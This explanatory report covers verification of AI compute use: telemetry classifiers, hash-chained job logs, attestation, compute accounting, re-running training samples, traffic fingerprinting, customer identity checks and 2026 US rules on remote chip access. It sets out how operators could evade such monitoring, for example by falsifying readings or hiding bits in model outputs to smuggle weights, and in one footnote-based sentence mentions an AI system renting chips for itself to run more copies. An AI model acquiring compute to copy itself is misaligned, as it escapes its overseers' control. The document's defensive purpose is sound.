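In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta describe a 150-megawatt data centre with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, about 10,000 times as many as in Rahman and Tajdari's largest test. Rahman and Tajdari, who trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate more. This is plausible, and their disguises did work less well on several chips than on one, but it remains a prediction.

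Data from large clusters is also messier. Ardestani and colleagues found that power readings from the supplies in Meta's racks were consistently too high, so they corrected them with sensors further up the electrical system. They also calculated that the data centre would do the most work with its chips limited to about 80% of full power. A classifier that relied on absolute power levels could misread such a cluster. The final version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier avoids this when separating training from inference by ignoring power levels and using only patterns.

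Larger models may also have slower training cycles, which the facility detector could miss because it searches for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, for example, assumed that chips training DeepSeek-R1 would exchange gradients roughly every ten seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say an inspector could detect slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of data. A five-second recording of a single chip could also miss a very large model's weight update, although every training recording by Gargiulo and Kulp contained at least one update.

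The hardware is also narrow. All the real measurements come from Nvidia chips, and Google's own chips have different sensors and software.

### False readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that nobody has altered their nine readings. That is reasonable when a cloud provider controls the customer's operating system, but much less so when a company owns its chips or rents bare machines, because it could then change the software that reports the readings. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust and that a well-funded owner can modify the chips. A more accurate classifier would not help if the readings were falsified.

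An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering. It also provides less information, because a sensor on the cable measures only current, while the nine built-in readings include memory use and data traffic. Neither kind of reading contains a customer's code or data, though both may reveal something about the customer's work.

An inspector who knows that a job is training still needs a reliable count of its chips and hours to compare it with a compute threshold. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone set only a weak bound on the amount of hidden computing.

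### When one job does both

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful, because some chips in a reinforcement learning run may do only inference. A classifier that examined each chip separately would correctly label those chips as inference, even though their work is part of training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become so similar that regulators can no longer rely on the boundary between them.

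Here the operator can use the job record to correct the readings. If all the chips belong to one job and some of them are updating a model's parameters, the operator can count the whole job as training. If the developer runs training and inference as separate jobs, the operator can look for traffic between their machines, which Heim and colleagues regard as a sign that machines are working on the same task. The traffic would not show how much of the inference served the training run and how much served ordinary customers, so the operator would have to ask the developer.

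## Proving that the records are true and complete

A regulator that receives job records and chip readings from a cluster has to trust whoever administers it. On a Slurm cluster, a person with full administrator rights can replace the controller program, edit the accounting database and change the software that reports each chip's power and memory use. If they altered all three consistently, the records and readings would not contradict each other. If the developer owns the cluster, the administrator works for the company that the regulator wants to check.

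### Logs that reveal later changes

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct different data with the same hash. An operator can make a log tamper-evident by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry. The table shows three jobs, with invented and shortened hashes.

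| Entry | Job record | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Job 731204: 4,096 chips, 24 hours | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Job 731205: 4,096 chips, 24 hours | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3 | Job 731206: 512 chips, 3 hours | b940 | 25fa |

Suppose an administrator later changes the first job from 4,096 chips to 40. The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, e08d, which no longer matches the 7c1e in entry 2. The administrator can update entry 2, but this changes its hash, so entry 3 needs updating too. A program could rewrite the whole chain in seconds.

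The chain therefore helps only if someone outside the company holds a recent hash. If the operator had sent 25fa to the regulator on the evening of the third job, the regulator would see that the rewritten chain ends in a different hash and would know that someone had changed the history. A real hash is typically 32 bytes long, so the regulator would have very little to store.

An operator could do this today with ordinary software. A Slurm start script could add an entry when a job begins, and an end script could add another when it finishes. Administrators would have to stop overwriting old records, even for honest reasons. When Slurm's repair tool changes a job's end time, for example, the correction would have to be logged as a new entry.

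A hash chain does not check whether an entry is true when it is recorded. If the script writes "40 chips" for a job that is using 4,096, the chain will preserve the wrong number. It also can't reveal a job that nobody entered.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation deals with false entries by checking the software that writes them. It has five steps:

1. **Measured start-up.** As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before running it. The firmware measures the program that loads the operating system, and so on up to the scheduler. A security chip stores the results where later software cannot erase them.
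2. **A key in hardware.** The machine contains a secret key that its owner cannot read. In the H100, Nvidia fuses such keys into the chip during manufacture, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.
3. **A fresh challenge.** The verifier, such as a regulator, sends a random number that it has never used before. This stops the operator from sending back an old report.
4. **A signed report.** The machine signs the random number and the stored hashes with its secret key.
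5. **The comparison.** The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

If the hashes match the reference values, the verifier knows that the machine running Slurm's controller started with an approved version of the program. The measurement has to cover the submit plugins and configuration files as well as the program. Otherwise an administrator could run the approved program with job recording turned off, or let past use decay so that a cap never takes effect. Every legitimate update changes the hashes, so the verifier needs new reference values.

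Those reference values usually come from the manufacturer, whom a foreign government may not trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that both sides could produce the values together by simulating a correct start-up.

A machine that starts up with approved software may not still be running it an hour later, because the operator could restart it with another version after the check. Baker and colleagues suggest sending the machine challenges at random times and requiring a quick reply. They also suggest a hardware counter that advances whenever the machine runs without approved firmware.

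An attacker could also break into the approved software while it runs. Linux, the operating system on most clusters, has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. A smaller program that runs beneath Linux to keep the machine's software separated might need only tens of thousands of lines and would be easier to check. The security hardware has vulnerabilities too, and Intel reported that 55 became known in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions.

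### Signed readings from the chips

An approved scheduler can still write a false record, because it relies on people and other machines for its information. An administrator could describe a machine with eight H100s as having one old chip, or log in to it directly and start a training program without Slurm. The controller would pass attestation in both cases.

The log also needs readings signed by the chips themselves. Each chip could sign a reading that gives its serial number, the job number, the hours it worked and the operations it performed, and the scheduler could add these readings to the job record. If 4,096 chips had signed readings for a job that the scheduler listed as using 40, an inspector would see the discrepancy.

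The operator might respond by mixing in chips that do not sign anything. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip check its neighbours for the required software. Alternatively, the processor that controls the cluster could list every chip's identity in the signed record, so an inspector could spot additions and omissions.

The H100's existing operation counters are not secure enough for this, so a reliable version would need firmware that the chip's owner cannot replace.

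### Work that leaves no record

A log can be true without being complete. Suppose an operator removes 1,000 machines from Slurm's configuration and trains a model on them without using the scheduler. That run has no job record, but every entry in the log is still true, the hash chain is intact, and the controller passes its attestation.

Baker and colleagues treat checking truth and checking completeness as separate tasks. An inspector has to confirm that declared work happened as described and that known data centres did no undeclared work. Finding secret data centres is a third task, which involves tracking chips from the factory onwards.

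If each chip issues a signed certificate for its work, the operator might delete the inconvenient ones. A chip could guard against this by counting the certificates it issues, using a counter that can only go up. A verifier who received 50 certificates from a chip with a count of 51 would know that one was missing. Alternatively, the chip could limit its own functions until the verifier confirms that a certificate has arrived. Both options need suitable security features in every chip.

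### Compute accounting

An inspector can use compute accounting to look for work missing from the records. The inspector calculates how many GPU-hours the whole data centre could have supplied, subtracts the hours that the declared jobs account for, and asks about the rest.

Take a data centre with 10,000 H100s over 30 days, which makes 7.2 million GPU-hours. The operator declares a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, some inference and some idle time:

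| Use | GPU-hours the operator claims | GPU-hours the inspector accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 5.6 million | 4.5 million |
| Inference | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| Idle or under repair | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Unexplained | 0 | 1.1 million |
| **Total** | **7.2 million** | **7.2 million** |

The operator's numbers add up, but the inspector calculates the training run's share differently. In one of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector assumes that the operator worked efficiently:

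**GPU-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per GPU-hour × best realistic utilisation)**

The operator's claim implies a utilisation of 40%. If the inspector believes a skilled team could have reached 50%, they would expect the run to need only 4.5 million GPU-hours. The other 1.1 million might have been lost to poor engineering or used for a hidden run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a fifth of the EU's compute threshold, so gaps of this size would add up to the threshold in five months.

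The inspector has to assume high utilisation, because otherwise an operator that worked more efficiently than expected could secretly use the spare hours. But this puts honest operators with less skilled engineers under suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest giving these operators technical help to reach the assumed level, perhaps with compensation.

A second method is to estimate from power readings how many operations the chips performed and compare this with how many the declared jobs needed. The relationship between power and operations is complicated and depends on the type of work. Training programs also often recalculate results because that is quicker than fetching them from memory, so the chips perform more operations than the simple formula for the model predicts. The inspector has to decide how much extra to allow.

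A third method counts only the hours in which the chips' readings match the pattern expected from the declared job. This could support the first method, since a change that made training more efficient would probably alter the pattern. However, an operator might be able to finish a job early while imitating its usual readings, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test this.

Measuring the total GPU-hours is easier. An inspector could put a sealed electricity meter on each server's supply and watch the meters with cameras. Someone would still have to check the building for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

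### Re-running a sample of the work

Compute accounting fails if the operator exaggerates its declared work. In the example, the operator could account for all 5.6 million GPU-hours by claiming that the training run took 10^25 FLOP. It could also invent inference jobs or list the same job twice. An inspector needs a way to check that the declared work happened, without repeating all of it.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes re-running small parts of the training. At random moments, each chip's firmware would pause the work and store a hash of the model parameters in its memory. The developer would keep the parameters themselves, along with a transcript of the run containing the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the model from different stages.

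The inspector then chooses a few pairs of consecutive copies. For each pair, a computer trains the earlier copy on the recorded data and compares the result with the later copy. Small hardware differences keep the two from matching exactly, so the test allows a small margin. The test runs on an isolated cluster that both sides have secured, and the inspector learns the outcome without seeing the data or the model.

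The hashes on the chips connect the transcript to the machines that did the work. An inspector can collect them from a random sample of chips. Shavit considers an owner of 100,000 H100s that spreads a run of about 10^25 FLOP over a year. The run needs only 314 chips working at full speed. If each chip stores a hash every ten days on average, a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3% chance of providing evidence of the run. After 771 inspections in a year, the chance of finding at least one such chip is 90%. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP occupies many more chips, so 60 inspections would give the same chance.

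A dishonest developer could try to fake the transcript, and researchers have already fooled an early version of the test. Baker and colleagues list several defences from later work. The model's starting parameters and the order of its data can come from random numbers that the inspector can check. An inspector can also test whether each saved copy of the model has memorised the data it has just trained on, as a real one would.

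Reinforcement learning weakens these defences because the model produces much of its data during training, so nobody can shuffle it beforehand. Malicious code that looks like a training program could also copy finished parameters out of a data file, and re-running it would give the expected result. Shavit leaves finding a secure and efficient test to future research.

Re-running must also work for computations other than AI training. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish climate modelling from AI training on these chips, so he would at first exempt some of an owner's chips from logging. Baker and colleagues would re-run parts of a simulation in the same way as parts of a training run.

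### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) proposes monitoring the connections between a data centre and the outside world. A device on each connection would hash all the data passing through and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator would store the data.

Later, the inspector picks hashes at random and asks the operator to account for them. The operator takes the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same output. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the probability that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are.

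Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the light in the fibre, so the operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. The device also overwrites optional fields in the data packets and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that the operator can't hide messages in those fields or in the timing. The inspector could guess a short piece of text by hashing every likely phrase, so each hash has to cover at least about ten tokens.

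Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. In the worst case, the inspector would have to keep 200 petabytes of hashes a year and the operator 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Rounding differences can change the text when a calculation is repeated, so the checks have to allow some variation. An operator could use this variation to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. With 200,000 chips at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released some.

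The proposal also makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it does not prevent the work. A developer could train an undeclared model and keep it inside, perhaps sending out only a few short answers from it. The device would miss data sent over a secret cable or radio link, so the site also needs physical monitoring.

Monitoring the connections between servers would reveal more about the work itself. But at 100 gigabytes per second, the data from one connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Inspectors would have to rely on samples, and according to Baker and colleagues, no one has yet solved the problem of proving from samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

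### A second processor beside each AI chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several of these checks in one device. A sealed enclosure would contain the AI chip and a "guarantee processor", and all data to or from the chip would pass through that processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret key, so it could no longer sign statements.

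The guarantee processor issues signed receipts for the chip's work. If three groups of chips contribute 2 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model, their processors can combine the receipts into a statement that the model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. They can then convert that into a statement that it took less than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator needs only the second statement, which doesn't disclose the exact total.

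The receipts don't depend on the scheduler's records. Each intermediate version of the model carries a receipt for the training that produced it, back to the random starting parameters. The total would therefore cover the whole run, even if the developer had split it into hundreds of jobs under different names and accounts. Receipts for all other work and for idle time could show that no chip in the data centre had spare hours for an undeclared run.

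The processors still need ways to avoid counting the same work twice and to detect compute that enters in disguise, for example in a file that the developer describes as training data. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect strong physical protection and sophisticated checks to take several years. In an early version, a custom network card might act as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers, with locks, seals and cameras for protection.

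### How close the methods are to use

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The paper concludes that hardware could support verifiable reports of the compute used in training, but that the methods need more research on tampering, privacy and the variety of cluster designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) similarly classes building on commercial attestation as an engineering task, and proof of training, operation counters and guarantee processors as still needing research.

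The grades below follow those ratings where they exist. The grades for hash chains, compute accounting and traffic fingerprinting instead reflect whether anyone could set up the method with existing products.

| Method | What it would show | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained log | Nobody changed a record after sending its hash | Available now |
| Attestation of the scheduler | Approved software wrote the record | Prototype: companies sell the parts for cloud security |
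| Signed operation counts | The chips did the work in the record | Proposal |
| Compute accounting | No large job is missing | Proposal, though the meters exist |
| Re-running samples | Declared work really happened | Proposal, with limited experiments |
| Traffic fingerprinting | No undeclared results left the building | Proposal, built from existing types of parts |
| Guarantee processor | All of a chip's work, in signed totals | Proposal |

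On-site inspection is also available now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but it takes a lot of staff and cannot be continuous.

### Tenants and owners

A cloud tenant is easier to check than an owner because it never touches the machines, so it can attack the monitoring only through software. Existing security features were designed for that situation. Even if the tenant rents bare machines and installs its own scheduler, the provider can count the chips, meter their power and control who enters the building. The provider could also require an attestation report from the tenant's scheduler and keep its own copy of the log's latest hash. The tenant then couldn't rewrite the log's history without the provider's help.

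The provider earns money from the tenant, so a regulator still has to consider that it might help the tenant falsify both the job records and the bills. Sealed meters and occasional inspections would make this riskier, but the regulator would have to arrange them independently of the provider.

A company that owns its cluster can open the servers, and Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the H100's security features do not protect it from physical attack. However, opening and altering chips one by one is slow, and most such attacks leave damage that an inspector can find. The survey therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, which is easier to build than hardware that resists it completely.

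A government can also require a company to keep records and prosecute managers who falsify them. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the methods closest to being ready. They are less sure how well these would work against an employer that divided up the work so that only a few loyal people knew the truth.

If the owner is a state, it can pass laws to protect the secret, silence witnesses and order several companies to contribute chips to one hidden run. It might also persuade a chip maker to build a way around the monitoring into thousands of chips at once. Another state might then distrust the security features in all the installed chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and network devices outside the chips could avoid much of that expense,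 because inspectors could add some versions to existing data centres.

International inspections would need a staff similar in size to the one that inspects nuclear material. Shavit calculated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

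## Customer identity checks and the US rules on renting chips

Even a perfectly reliable job record shows only that an account such as "pretraining" used 4,096 chips for a month. A regulator also needs to know which company is behind the account and who owns that company. Banks learn this about their customers through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and researchers have proposed that compute providers do the same. Customer identity has mattered more since 19 November 2026, when a US rule took effect that can require a licence for chips in a foreign data centre if the data centre rents enough computing power to Chinese companies.

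### The steps of a check

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the duties of American banks to companies that rent out chips. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. A customer's order, or its total use so far, approaches a set amount of compute.
2. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compares them with government registries.
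3. It identifies the people who own or control the company. US financial rules count anyone with at least 25% of the ownership or with substantial control. The provider records each person's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number.
4. It asks what the customer will use the chips for and whether it will sublet any of them.
5. It keeps a record of its decision, including any refusal, and watches for later changes, such as a larger contract or a pattern of use that does not fit the stated purpose.
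6. It reports the customer to the government if the customer fits a high-risk profile. Warning signs include a name on a sanctions list, money from an unclear source, or an order for far more compute than the leading models need.
7. It refuses or cuts off a customer that the law bars or that does not complete the check.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the trigger at the total FLOP used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023, so that only a handful of developers would face the full check. The provider would estimate the total from the chip-hours it bills, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the trigger. If the trigger were 10^25 FLOP and utilisation were 40%, a customer with 4,096 H100s would get the first warning after about 36 days and reach the trigger after 71, which would give the provider five weeks to finish the check.

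In practice, the provider would usually know much earlier, because a customer who wants thousands of chips has to negotiate with the sales team and often wait for capacity. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far below or far above the trigger.

A developer's experiments can bring its total compute use to two to four times that of the final run. This matters less for an identity check than for a cap, because a cap that applies too early stops the customer's training, while a premature check adds some paperwork.

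The customer's stated purpose is the hardest item to verify. A provider can see whether the customer ordered chips with the fast connections that training needs, and can compare the hours used with their plan.

Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that identity checks could also make it harder for an AI system to rent chips for itself, perhaps to run more copies. Every large customer would have to be a legal entity with identifiable owners.

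### Tying the identity to a scheduler account

The check produces a file on a company, but Slurm tracks only accounts and users. A provider could connect the two with a customer number. If a company passes the check and becomes customer C-2087, for example, the administrator creates a Slurm account called c2087, with subaccounts for the customer's teams, and lists the people who may use them. The administrator must also turn on the setting that makes Slurm reject jobs from anyone not on the list. Every job record will then contain the customer's number, and a separate table will match that number to the company, its ultimate parent, the parent's headquarters and the date of the last check.

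A submit plugin could compare each job with a local copy of this table and reject the job if the customer's check has expired. The administrator would suspend the customer by setting the account's job limit to zero. In Kubernetes, each customer could have its own namespace, and an admission service would check and reject jobs as the plugin does.

The table has to keep its old entries because companies can change owners. If a company in Shenzhen buys C-2087 in March, the jobs from February and April will show the same account but belong to different ultimate parents. An inspector with only the current table would attribute the February jobs to the new parent.

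The account also identifies whoever signed the contract, who may not be the person using the chips. A customer can share its password or resell its capacity, and the job record would look the same. When a customer rents bare machines, the provider can tie the identity only to the lease, which covers particular machines between two dates.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues would make identity checks part of a broader role for compute providers. One of their comparisons is with airlines, which have to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some travellers. They give providers four similar roles, and the scheduler can help with each:

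| Role | What the provider does | How the scheduler could help |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models, data and buildings from theft and attack | Keep customers' jobs on separate machines |
| Record keeper | Stores who used how much compute | Supply job records |
| Verifier | Checks the customer's identity and its claims about its work | Supply chip counts and hours to compare with the claims |
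| Enforcer | Restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules | Reject jobs, lower limits or suspend accounts |

As a record keeper, a provider mostly stores data it already has, such as an entry showing that C-2087 used 4,096 chips for 71 days. It becomes a verifier when it compares that entry with the customer's claim to be adjusting small models.

Providers can keep records without sending them to the government. Heim and colleagues would leave most records with the provider, which would release them when a law or warrant required it. They would consider automatic reports for cases such as a very large training run. After an accident, the stored records could also help investigators find out who had developed a model.

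Security is the easiest role for a provider to accept, because customers already pay for it, while enforcement is the hardest, because it means turning away paying customers. Heim and colleagues would also apply the roles to companies that train on their own chips, so that having no customers would not exempt them, though these companies would then be verifying themselves.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

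The US Commerce Department first tried to regulate cloud companies directly. In Executive Order 14110, President Biden told the department to make American providers identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model. Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order, which President Trump issued in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously.

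Heim and colleagues wanted the proposal to cover American customers too, because a domestic developer can train a dangerous model. They also wanted providers to verify what customers told them and to act on violations.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to report foreign training runs but left in place the separate 2021 order on identity checks. In 2026 Commerce instead attached conditions to the export of the chips themselves.

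### Chips sold to China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides case by case whether Nvidia's H200 and similar chips may go to China and Macau. It refused by default until its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January.

An exporter that wants this more lenient review must send the Bureau a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and a list of the intended remote users that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. If the buyer rents out the chips, it must keep out military and intelligence users. It must not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the application, unless the Bureau agrees.

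The exporter collects this information, but the buyer in China has to do the checking. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to screen out the Chinese military, and the Bureau would receive a description of the screening procedure instead of its results. The list of users also names only expected users. To learn who actually used the chips, an official would need the buyer's job records, which the rule does not specifically require anyone to keep or submit. However, the Bureau says it will routinely confirm the exporter's statements "using any methods it deems appropriate".

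Under the January rule, the Bureau still presumes it will refuse exports to Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese company therefore had little chance of getting a licence to own H200s in Malaysia, but it could rent them there from someone else.

### Chips rented in other countries

This gap came from the Bureau's legal advice in 2009, repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rules controlled things that left the country, such as chips and software, and a customer who rents time on a distant chip receives neither.

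Members of Congress had been trying to restrict remote access to controlled chips. A July 2023 bill would have banned support for remote use of these chips by users in China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still works by controlling the chips. A company needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to move them between or within foreign countries, if it has "knowledge" that they are for a data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing power to "restricted companies". These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau reviews licence applications case by case.

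"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in US export rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.)

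Whoever exports or sells the chips must get the licence. If the data centre later starts renting to restricted companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get one. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. The rules also cover servers assembled abroad, however small the American share of their value.

US export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. It includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A data centre that never asks who owns its customers therefore can't safely claim ignorance. The November rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership from the restricted countries. In effect, an overseas data centre with American chips now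 needs a KYC check to know whether it is breaking the law.

Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster add that the rule's claims about the legality of arrangements that existed before it took effect are contestable.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows to each visitor. A job's purpose therefore matters legally, but job records have no field for it. A social media company could train a recommender and a chatbot on the same machines from the same account. Most classifiers that researchers have tested distinguish training from other work, so they would not help here, because both jobs are training. The provider would have to rely largely on what the customer told it.

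The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States. The Bureau's summary refers to overseas data centres, and a chip that stays in the country is not exported. If so, a restricted company could rent thousands of chips in Texas without triggering the licence requirement. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify that customer, so the two approaches cover different cases.

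### How many chips the limit allows

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers, that is 989 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, it is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The chip is twice as fast with numbers half as long, so the result hardly changes and a customer gains nothing by switching formats. The table uses Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds.

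| Chip | Trillions of operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Machines with eight chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 15,824 | 759 | 95 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Renting 760 H100s for a year would cost about $13 million, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. This is a small cluster by the standards of leading developers. Meta used about 20 times as many chips for Llama 3.

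The limit applies to the size of a cluster, whereas the EU and California thresholds apply to the total compute of a run. A restricted company could run just under 760 H100s indefinitely. At 40% utilisation, it would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after nearly 13 months. Matching the 6 million GPU-hours used for Apertus would take about 11 months, and matching those used for Llama 3.1 405B would take more than four and a half years. The limit therefore slows a developer down without ruling out any particular model, but because models go out of date within months, delaying one by years has much the same effect as ruling it out.

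### The records that would show compliance

A provider would need to show how much computing power restricted companies had at any one time. Slurm holds part of the evidence, and the rest comes from the KYC file and the provider's other records.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Job record | Which customer used the chips |
| Ultimate parent and its headquarters | KYC file | Whether the customer is a restricted company |
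| Chip type and number | Job record, if Slurm tracks GPUs by type | The TPP |
| Start and end times | Job record | Which jobs overlapped |
| List of machines | Job record and inventory | Which data centre they were in |
| Connections between sites | Network records | Whether to add the sites together |
| Quota or lease | Scheduler settings or contract | How many chips the customer could have used |

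The times matter because a daily total can hide a violation. For example, two restricted companies might rent H100s from one provider. Company A uses 512 chips at one site from 8:00 to 20:00, and company B uses 256 at a linked site from 14:00 to 22:00. From 14:00 to 20:00 they use a combined 768 chips, or about 12.15 million TPP, which is over the limit. But a bill that showed only the day's total of 8,192 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 341 chips running around the clock, would appear to be within the limit.

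This example adds the two customers together. The Bureau's introduction refers to power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describe a total for "companies", so a cautious provider would count all the companies together. Sites are linked if their network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as one. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing they sell to restricted companies from the rest. They also suggest that companies comment on how the Bureau adds up TPP, which they can do until 19 January 2027.

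Job records might also understate how many chips count toward the limit. Morrison Foerster describes the limit in terms of access, so a customer who reserved 1,000 chips but left them idle could exceed it. A quota or lease would be better evidence of access than a list of jobs.

That makes this limit much easier to enforce with a scheduler than a cap on FLOP. Kubernetes quotas restrict the number of chips in use at one time, as the November rule requires, although they can't limit a run's total computation. Slurm can set the same kind of limit on an account and everything under it. A provider could put all its restricted customers under one account with a limit of 752 H100s, or 94 machines, and Slurm would hold any jobs that exceeded it. If linked sites had separate Slurm clusters, the provider would have to divide the 752 chips between them. Nobody would need to estimate utilisation, or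 to work out what the jobs were doing unless the customer claimed the recommender exemption. For bare machines, the provider could count the machines in each lease.

### Shell companies

All this depends on the provider knowing who its customers are. A company in Shenzhen that wants 2,000 chips in Malaysia could set up a holding company in a country that keeps company ownership secret, and use it to own a Singapore firm that signs the contract. The Slurm account would belong to a registered Singapore company. The provider would find the Chinese parent only by tracing the full chain of ownership, and a hired director might conceal who was in charge.

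Egan and Heim acknowledged that shell companies had caused trouble for the US agency that polices financial crime. They hoped a new law would help. From January 2024, it required companies registered in the United States to tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. Even without that exemption, the law would have done little about a Singapore firm with no business in the United States.

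They also answered that few customers need this much compute, so officials could investigate each one. That was more convincing for a trigger at GPT-4's level, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train, than it is for a limit that a customer can exceed for $13 million a year. Funding with no clear source, or large flows of data between a customer's machines and China, may still expose the customer.

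### Cost and enforcement

Egan and Heim expected KYC checks on compute to be cheap. Companies have already given their banks most of the same documents, and the largest providers have staff who can do the work. Compute providers have far fewer customers than banks, so their costs would be much lower than the figures critics of such schemes can cite from finance. Banks and other financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. However, a small data centre in Southeast Asia may have no compliance department to do the checks.

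Official estimates are a poor guide to the compliance burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security predicted that the January rule would add 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year. That is about 17 minutes per application, which might be enough to fill in the form but is hardly enough to trace a customer's owners.

A rule also needs someone to enforce it. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Egan and Heim concluded that penalties for deliberate violations have to be large enough to hurt, and also suggested paying whistleblowers. They proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department that would draw on expertise from other agencies, the AI industry and researchers. For comparison, the 2024 budget gave the financial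 crime agency $229 million, including money for 350 employees.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for a large training run. Much smaller sites would also need watching, because 760 H100s can exceed the November limit and draw only about 1 megawatt before cooling.

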